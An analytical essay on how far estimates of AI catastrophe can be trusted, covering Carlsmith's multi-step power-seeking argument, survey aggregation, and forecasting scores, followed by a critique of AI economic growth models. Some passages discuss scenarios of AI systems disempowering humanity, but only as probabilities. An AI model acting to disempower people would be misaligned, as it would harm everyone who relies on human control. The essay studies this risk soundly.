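Of the two original grants, the worst-case rule favours Grant A because it guards against a poor result. Grant B has the smaller maximum regret, so it is favoured by the rule of minimising regret, which guards against missing a very good result. DiGiovanni mentions minimising regret and hedging as possible approaches when the permissive rule leaves too many options open, but does not commit to either.

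The pilot looks best in the table because it lets the funder postpone the hard choice until she knows more. However, she may not be able to fund a pilot that is informative enough. A small trial of a training programme can show a good deal about the full programme, but a few months of lobbying may show very little about whether governments will sign a treaty.

The method also depends on which scenarios the analysts include. If they added one in which p is 20%, Grant A's largest regret would rise from 400 to 1,900. If they dropped every scenario in which p is above 1%, Grant A would have no regret. Analysts can avoid assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but they still have to decide which scenarios are worth considering, and that is a large part of what people disagree about with advanced AI.

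## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe are more than guesses

The funder's 2% was at least an estimate about treaties, and governments have signed many of those. No AI system has ever taken control away from humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of such an event are guesses, and that governments should not act on them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

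1. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can point to similar past events, derive the probability from a model they both trust, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.
2. No past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe.
3. Nobody has a reliable model of how one would come about.
4. Judgement has to draw on past events or a model too, and nobody can test a forecaster's skill at estimating this kind of risk.
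5. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept.
6. So governments should not base restrictions on estimates of AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, a group that seems to include philanthropic funders. A funder does not compel anyone, so she is free to act on a hunch. But she has no better evidence than a government does, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the evidence, her estimate is still a guess. And if she pays for a campaign to restrict AI that relies on her estimate, the people it would restrict can ask her to justify the estimate.

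### Similar events and reliable models

Most risk estimates come from past events. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which data it uses. Comparable events are harder to choose in geopolitics, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone belongs to wider groups, such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to work out whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

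They call this a difference of degree and largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records some critics' stricter view that a valid probability needs both earlier occurrences and a known mechanism. That standard would also rule out most forecasts of wars.

Molly Hickman, who replied to the essay while working at the forecasting site Metaculus, uses war as her main comparison. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and the analyst James Acton compared forecasting their use today to predicting the 2024 US election from those held before 1804. He still thought it worth trying, partly because it makes people ask how events such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would change the odds. That is a good reason to make an estimate, but Acton's comparison gives little reason to expect it to be accurate.

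Her other example is stronger. In December 2021 commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, while the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. The estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast summarised confusing evidence better than the commentary did. But the forecasters could follow events daily, and they learned the outcome within months.

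A model can make up for missing precedents if the system is simple enough. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to larger ones. They use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

Extrapolation is much less reliable when people are involved. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism over fifty years, a figure titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the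 calculation extends it over seven more. A slight downward curve in the trend could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and deaths involving today's systems would be weak evidence about the risk from much more capable ones.

The natural baseline for estimating the risk from an asteroid is that nobody deflects it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and making a system do what its users want is part of making a product. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about the risk just because they expect different amounts of safety work.

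### Multiplying the stages

Forecasters without a model often split the question into parts. In a reply about nuclear forecasting posted under the name Jhrosenberg, two forecasters accepted that nuclear war is close to a definitional example of Knightian uncertainty. But they thought that breaking the problem into pieces moved it closer to measurable risk.

Carlsmith does this for AI in six steps. Multiplying his probabilities in order gives a 52% chance that the first two steps both hold, 21% for the first three, 14% for the first four, 5.4% for the first five and 5.1% for all six.

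He supported each figure with reasons, not data. For example, he gave a 40% chance that AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale is still very far from humans losing control of the world. But he thought that if AI systems had already done that much damage, things would be looking dire. Someone else could accept both reasons and say 20% or 60%.

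Small disagreements of this kind compound when the steps are multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and raising the last to 100% gives 12.7%, while subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Two people who are each within ten points of Carlsmith on every step can therefore differ by a factor of about eight on the total. Carlsmith could have reached his revised figure of more than 10% by changing no estimate by more than ten points.

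As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote the steps so that each described a way of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95% for avoiding it. He didn't think this did much to remove bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

A more serious worry is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes the final estimate too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. Silver probably went wrong by treating the stages as unrelated, because a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he is stronger than he looked.

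Carlsmith tries to allow for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. But such probabilities are hard to estimate. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which companies have already released dangerous systems and governments have failed to respond adequately to the warnings. If she pictures something closer to the present, her figure will probably be too low.

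One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, questions the report's structure. It is framed around how the world might avoid a catastrophe, but he thinks it more natural to ask how the world could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. This choice can greatly change the estimate. With three conditions that each have an even chance, the risk is 12.5% if catastrophe requires all three, but 87.5% if safety does.

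Carlsmith replied in the forum discussion that chains do raise such questions, but that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Both points seem right, so the result depends partly on how the author divides up the claim. Some people divide it up without estimating its probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of catastrophe into four components, finds no expert estimates of any of them, and declines to make a prediction.

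### Averaging over uncertain stages

Even when people agree on the stages, someone has to combine their different numbers. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder, Alex Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's stages. Bates asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, already existed. Their average answers for the six stages were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

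Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random person's answer for every stage and multiplied the six answers together. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. The essay's best estimate was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original product.

The low results come from multiplication. Six draws of 60% give a product of 4.7%. If one draw is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%. A very low draw at any stage therefore makes the product low, and a high draw at another stage can't make up for it.

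That explains why so many simulations came out low, but not why 1.6% should be the best estimate. Bates got that figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds: convert each probability to odds, average their logarithms, and convert the result back. The same 42 people's answers give very different totals depending on which average is used and when:

| Method | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
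|---|---|---|
| Average each stage, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, not from taking uncertainty into account. With ordinary averages, the simulations give practically the same answer as multiplying the average probabilities of the stages, because when the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

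For a funder deciding what to do, the ordinary average is usually the right one. Suppose she knows that one of two experts is right, but not which. One says the risk is 1% and the other says 50%. Her own probability should be the ordinary average, 25.5%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. If she relied on the lower figure and sold for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe, she would expect to lose 15.5 cents. Bates treats the simulations as different worlds we might be living in, so the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average across them. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, but for pooling the opinions of people who have all considered the same evidence.

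Mixing different people's answers can also lower the estimate. If an optimist says 20% at each of six stages and a pessimist says 90%, their totals are about 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.8%, because most mixtures contain several of the optimist's low numbers. This makes sense if people's errors at different stages are unrelated, but much less sense if the optimist and the pessimist disagree because they have different views of the world, since one of them is then likely to be nearer the truth at every stage. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the stages are correlated.

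These statistical choices could have affected how the Future Fund spent its money. According to Bates, the fund's central estimate was 15%. The fund treated moves to 7% or 35% as major updates, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would cause a major change of direction. Four of the six totals in the table lie between 7% and 35%, and the other two are below 3%. The same opinions could therefore have left the fund's strategy unchanged or changed it drastically, depending on the statistical method.

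The estimates for individual stages may be more useful than the total. In the survey, the 14 self-described experts differed from the rest mainly on whether an AI that had gained dangerous capabilities would go on to disempower nearly everyone. They put the probability at 75.9%, against 57.0% for the whole group. Bates recommended more research on that question, and a funder could follow the advice without deciding which total is right.

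### Judgement and track records

All these calculations start from personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". But risk scientists often use probabilities based on judgement when frequencies can't capture their uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) advises assessors to describe the knowledge behind each estimate and how strong it is. For AI catastrophe, assessors would often have little knowledge to describe.

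Estimates differ widely, even among people who spent months trying to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and rewording a question can change the answers by much more. titotal describes a survey in which the median college graduate saw a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Asking for a percentage may lead people to give numbers above 1%, and the examples may lead them to give odds like those of a lottery. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. The people surveyed were not specialists, so the result doesn't show that specialists' answers would change as easily.

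titotal also warns against a mistaken kind of humility. Someone who knows nothing about the Yellowstone supervolcano might offer 5% for a giant eruption in the next fifty years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Adjusting for unknown flaws in one's own model, as Ngo does, risks the same mistake if the adjustment always goes upwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster who can't explain her judgement about a rare event can't rely on her track record instead. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. They forecast different sets of events, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F is the better forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred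 million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that she would score better than G.

The numbers are so large because G's fault hardly affects her score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so on the other 99 she does exactly what F does. When the true probability is some smaller p, reporting 1% adds (0.01 − p)² to her expected Brier penalty. That is 0.000033 on average for the rare events, and only 0.00000033 when spread over all her forecasts. Luck has a far larger effect, since single scores have a variance of about 0.1. The variance of an average over N forecasts is 0.1/N, so for luck to shrink to the size of the gap, N has to be about

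0.1 / 0.00000033² ≈ 900 billion.

Under the logarithmic score, the gap is larger, about 0.000025 per forecast, and the same calculation gives 160 million forecasts. In general, if G's floor is ε, the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "empirically undetectable", but that depends heavily on how the test is set up. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under either score. About 1,000 of those events would have true probabilities below 1%. Around five of these would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. A tournament made up entirely of rare events could therefore detect G's overestimation with about 1,000 questions. Larger errors would take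 fewer questions to detect. A forecaster who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance would expect three of them to happen in 300 questions. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

Asking a few hundred questions is demanding but possible. It is harder to find rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for skill at forecasting them to carry over. The argument about track records therefore relies mostly on the earlier claim that no such events exist, and the huge numbers support it less than they seem to.

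Hickman thinks track records on short-term AI questions help, because people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably have a poor understanding of what drives it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones if the questions are clear. A good record on such questions would be evidence about Carlsmith's first step, that powerful systems become feasible, but much weaker evidence about whether people could stop such systems from taking over.

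Scoring may also encourage high estimates, because for rare events the logarithmic score penalizes forecasts that are too low far more than those that are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, though more exactly she should report the average. If she thinks 2% and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be right, she should say about 1%, which is a hundred times the lower figure but only half the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a median might be closer to what people mean by a belief. But she would also need the average for a bet, so a high estimate isn't necessarily inflated.

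### Unreliable in both directions

Being unable to estimate the risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as if they knew more than their argument allows. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Hickman asks how much the restrictions would increase it. A claim that a policy raises a probability is itself an estimate, and it needs evidence just as a forecast of 10% does.

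They also list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. titotal's list includes biases in both directions. Researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own field, but people also tend to assume the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that might distress them.

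The burden of proof is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, so a funder or minister can't use it as evidence about how worried to be.

Hickman argues that numerical estimates are more informative than words like "negligible". She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the worrier gives it 80%. When such an attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe therefore rises to one in a thousand and the worrier's only to 10.2%, and the size of each change shows how much the attack surprised them.

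The sceptic's numbers can't all be right, however. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it give a risk of one in 100,000 through that route alone, which is ten times the sceptic's original total. Hickman probably chose the figures only for illustration, but they support her case better than she intended, since nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had just said "negligible". Fixing it would make the sceptic's estimates consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

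Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests that researchers who can't estimate the probability precisely can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures work under a range of conditions. But a policy that is worth having when the risk is negligible may be far too weak if the risk is 20%, so it also needs to be tested against high estimates. Research on containing a misbehaving AI could be worth funding in either case. A long halt to AI development would give up a great deal for little benefit if the risk is tiny, but might be well worth it at 20%, so deciding on a halt still requires judging which estimate is closer to the truth.

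## How growth models turn uncertain assumptions into growth rates

How much we would give up by halting AI development for a long time depends on how fast AI would otherwise make the economy grow. Published estimates from growth models range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to infinite output within a few decades. Most of that gap comes from a handful of inputs that nobody has measured well.

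### A share times a saving

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets one of the lowest estimates from a single multiplication. He uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, then

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving.

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If AI saved 10% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of GDP, TFP would rise by 0.5%.

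Acemoglu built the share from two studies. In one, GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 work tasks, and from those ratings he calculated that 20% of US labour, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI. The other estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of GDP. For the saving, he averaged two experiments, in which ChatGPT made people 40% faster at short writing tasks and an AI assistant made customer service agents 14% faster. The average is 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is 14.4%. Multiplying the share by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a gain of 0.66% over ten years. With some extra investment in response, GDP rises by 1.16%.

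The first four rows of this table are Acemoglu's own calculations. The others put different inputs into his formula.

| Assumption | Share of GDP | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn | 4.6% | 14.4% (easy), 3.7% (hard) | 0.53% |
| Add an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
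| 30% of exposed tasks profitable, not 23% | 6% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| Both of the previous two changes | 6% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| People work ten times as fast | 4.6% | 48% | 2.2% |
| Ten times as fast, all exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 48% | 9.6% |

Acemoglu's results are close together because he changes each input only a little. The weakest input is probably the 23%, which he took from computer vision and applied to writing, programming and everything else because he had no other source. He warned that this was "not an innocuous step". His estimates of the savings come from experiments with systems such as ChatGPT-3.5, which are far behind current ones.

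In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) compared his estimate, based on experiments, with one based on Anthropic's data about how people use AI. Both have AI reaching about 18–20% of wages, but the experiments found people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. Adhikari attributes a sixteenfold gap in the results to this difference. But speed can't explain that much in Acemoglu's formula as he applies it, because AI can't save more than 100% of labour costs. Even an infinite speed-up would multiply his result by only 3.7. Getting close to sixteen also requires dropping the assumption that most exposed tasks aren't worth automating. The gap therefore depends at least as much on assumptions about what firms will find profitable as on assumptions about how fast the technology is.

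Acemoglu wrote that neither factor can be estimated accurately, so there is little support for the second decimal place of 0.66%. He still thinks the figure is probably an upper bound, because firms adopt new technology slowly and have to reorganise to use it. But the bound covers only the effects in his formula, and the highest projections depend on effects he left out. He excluded any revolutionary effect of AI on science because he thought advances on that scale unlikely within ten years, and his main estimate doesn't count the benefits of useful new kinds of work.

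### What happens when some tasks become free

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. For large changes, the effect on output also depends on how much the tasks that AI transforms rely on the tasks it doesn't. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

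Most of these models handle this with a constant-elasticity formula. Suppose output Y depends on two groups of tasks, and A and B are the amounts of each that get done. Then

Y^ρ = aA^ρ + bB^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights a and b reflect how important each group is, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one group can replace the other. At σ = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 or above, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

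When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If AI makes A unlimited, A^ρ therefore shrinks to zero and only the term for B remains. In a competitive market, the two terms are proportional to what people spend on each group. If A had a share s of spending, the right-hand side falls to 1 − s of its old value, and solving for output gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If AI makes unlimited the tasks that account for half of all spending, output doubles at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is 1, and rises 2⁹ = 512-fold at σ = 0.9, where the exponent is 9. The table adds two cases from Jones and Tonetti (2026). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* covers unlimited software, which is about 2% of GDP, and unlimited cognitive work, which is about a third.

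| σ | Software unlimited | Cognitive work unlimited | Half of all tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005× | 1.11× | 1.19× |
| 0.3 | 1.009× | 1.19× | 1.35× |
| 0.5 | 1.02× | 1.5× | 2× |
| 0.75 | 1.06× | 3.4× | 8× |
| 0.9 | 1.20× | 38× | 512× |

These figures hold everything else fixed. If labour were the only input to production, and the workers who had done the automated half moved to the other half and were just as productive there, output would double again.

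When the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1, output has no ceiling. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes an analysis in which people can do about 34% of tasks remotely and the remote workforce grows a thousandfold. Output rose 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, and between 1.5-fold and 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Putting 34% and 1,000 into the constant-elasticity formula gives 303 and 1.5, so the choice of elasticity can explain nearly all of the difference. Barnett estimated the elasticity from the shift to remote work during the pandemic. That shift shows how well a video call replaces a meeting, which seems a weak guide to how well a thousand extra analysts would replace a nurse.

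Economists mostly prefer values of σ below 1, and Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to this point. But even specialists who agree that σ is low use different values. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft used 0.5, and their March draft used 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, discusses Jones's case for slow growth with a value of 0.2. In the case of half of all tasks, those values imply gains of 100%, 35% and 19%.

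Bayesian Investor also objects that the elasticity σ stops mattering once AI can do the remaining tasks too, because no group B is left to hold output back. The disagreement is then over how general AI will become.

### When research speeds up research

So far AI has only made existing work cheaper. The projections of explosive growth rely on AI that also produces new ideas. Let Q be the stock of ideas, or the quality of AI software, and R the amount of research. A standard equation for new ideas is

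rate of new ideas = k × R^λ × Q^φ.

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. If φ is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder. Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of ideas,

k × R^λ / Q^(1 − φ).

With a fixed number of researchers and φ below 1, growth fades as Q rises. People have kept it going by adding researchers. Growth stays steady if R^λ rises as fast as Q^(1 − φ). Ideas then grow r times as fast as research, where r = λ/(1 − φ).

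Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as good runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to Q, and the growth rate becomes proportional to Q^(λ + φ − 1). If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and the growth rate still falls toward zero. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and Q reaches infinity at a finite date.

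Suppose the first doubling of Q takes a year and λ is 1. Then r matters as follows:

| r | Each doubling takes | Q becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 times as long as the last | never |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | never |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 39% less time | about 2.5 years |

People have used all of these values. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier work on research productivity in the wider economy, which makes r one third. For AI software alone, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range for r of roughly 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes values that produce a slowdown and values that produce an explosion within three years.

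Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how the conventional model estimates r from historical data. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, r is above 1. But the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments have both been growing. If most of the progress came from the experiments, adding AI researchers without adding computers would help much less than r implies. Epoch AI's own concern is how far research can be split among many AI systems working in parallel.

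Ideas can also feed back through the rest of the economy, because better machines raise output and some of that output pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth explodes if these economic and technological feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A review by Trammell and Korinek finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

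Jones and Tonetti combine all the feedback into one number, Φ, which plays the same role as r and has the same threshold of 1. They calculate it twice. If machines keep improving at the pace they have across US business, Φ is 0.95. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, it is 2.06. Below the threshold, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ),

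where n is population growth, which they put at 1% a year. At Φ = 0.95 that is 19% a year. At 0.90 it would be 9%, and at 0.99 it would be 99%.

Nobody knows Φ to two decimal places. It depends, among other things, on the share of income that eventually goes to owners of capital, which is about 36% in the model. If the share were 38%, Φ would be just above 1 and growth would explode. According to the paper's figures, the actual US share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

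Their nearer-term results are much less fragile. In the business case, growth takes so long to approach its final rate that it is only 2.5% in 2075. Between the January and March drafts, changes to the parameters moved the main case from above the threshold to below it, so growth no longer exploded, but the extra income AI brings by 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%. A funder could reasonably put some weight on the nearer-term results and hardly any on the long-run ones.

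History doesn't settle which side of the threshold the world is on. In an Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. He notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, whereas growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000. He explains that for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if output can buy more AI workers. An economist would therefore forecast growth of about 2% a year by extrapolating from the last 150 years, but explosive growth by extrapolating from the last 10,000.

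Infinite output is physically impossible, so a singularity in one of these models means that growth becomes very fast until something outside the model stops it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner avoid infinity by tying growth after full automation to growth in computing hardware, which has historically been 20–30% a year. This requires energy and other inputs to keep up, which they explicitly assume.

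### Conditional results and forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published projections in one table. It lists the investment bank Goldman Sachs at 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek at 2.8. People who work on AI tend to give higher figures. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Dario Amodei on 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles, apparently every year, in the 2030s.

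At the lower end, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Aghion and Bunel, who use much the same kind of task data as Acemoglu but make different assumptions about adoption and profitability. They estimate that AI will add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly eight to twenty times Acemoglu's result.

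Many of these numbers are conditional estimates, although listing them together makes them look like competing forecasts of one quantity. The table gives the main condition behind some of them.

| Source | Result | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points of extra productivity growth a year for ten years | AI only cuts costs on existing tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, business case | 2.5% growth in 2075 | Machines improve at their historical pace |
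| Jones and Tonetti, computer case | Nearly 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 | Machines everywhere improve as computers have, and no essential task needs a person forever |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | 20–30% growth | AI can do all work, and energy keeps up |
| Davidson and colleagues | Singularity within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of work elsewhere |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation* | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour |

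Karger and colleagues attribute the 50% in the last row to Erdil and Besiroglu, who themselves conclude that explosive growth seems plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted.

Turning a conditional result into a forecast requires the probability of the condition. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will do all work by 2040, and that growth would be 30% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Her average forecast for 2040 is 4.8%, and her median is 2%. She could agree with every equation in the model that produces the 30% figure and still give 2% as her forecast, because the model assumes that AI does all work. A newspaper would therefore be wrong to report her 2% and the modeller's 30% as a disagreement.

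Karger and colleagues report that Cunningham attributes disagreement about growth mainly to disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In their own survey, however, most of the disagreement among experts was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. The bottleneck formula makes this plausible, because the predictions of two economists who both expect AI to take over half of all tasks can still differ by a factor of 256 if one sets σ at 0.5 and the other at 0.9.

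### What US productivity figures can test

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. This figure can't distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from zero or from one several times as large, so it doesn't confirm his estimate.

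Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, independently from year to year, and that economists know what the trend would have been without AI. An effect of one point a year, near the top of Adhikari's range, would reach two standard errors after four years. Acemoglu's 0.064 points a year would take nearly a thousand years. In practice nobody knows the trend without AI, so even the larger effect would take longer than four years to establish. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it differs from the TFP in Acemoglu's formula.

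The figures are more useful for testing projections in which very fast growth should already have started. In Jones and Tonetti's computer case, growth is 4.2% when the simulation starts in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. The 2.1% figure is for output per hour, not income per person, but it is far enough below that path to suggest that the whole economy isn't yet behaving like the computer industry, though it could still begin to.

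AI doesn't do all work, so productivity figures from 2026 cannot test predictions about what would happen if it did. Even a decade of disappointing productivity growth might be weak evidence about later growth. Acemoglu cites research suggesting that gains from digital technology follow a J-shaped curve, with a flat part that lasts at least twenty years while firms reorganise. In Jones and Tonetti's business case, a future in which people always keep some tasks and one in which growth explodes look the same for the next 75 years.

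### The dispute over climate models

Economists have argued about similar models in climate policy. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that the models governments use to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide are "close to useless" for policy analysis and create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

He had three main complaints. The first was that modellers choose some inputs arbitrarily, above all the discount rate, which sets how much future damage counts today. At 2% a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth $13.80 today, and at 5% it is worth 76 cents. He also argued that the equations linking temperature to economic loss have no real basis in theory or data. If 3 degrees of warming costs 2% of GDP, 6 degrees would cost 8% if losses rise with the square of temperature and 16% if they rise with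 the cube, and nobody has observed 6 degrees of warming to know which is right. Finally, he thought the models were useless for understanding a climate catastrophe, which he considered the most important reason to act.

Defenders replied that governments have to put some value on cutting carbon emissions. A US appeals court had ruled in 2008 that a regulator could not treat that value as zero just because estimates varied. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), defended the use of models in US regulation while calling for better ones. John Weyant, in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), stressed that people learn from the models how policies, technologies and costs interact, which can be useful even if the main estimate is poor.

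Pindyck suggested asking experts about the likelihood and cost of extreme outcomes, and he later ran such a survey. This approach is more open about relying on judgement, but it produces the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject for AI.

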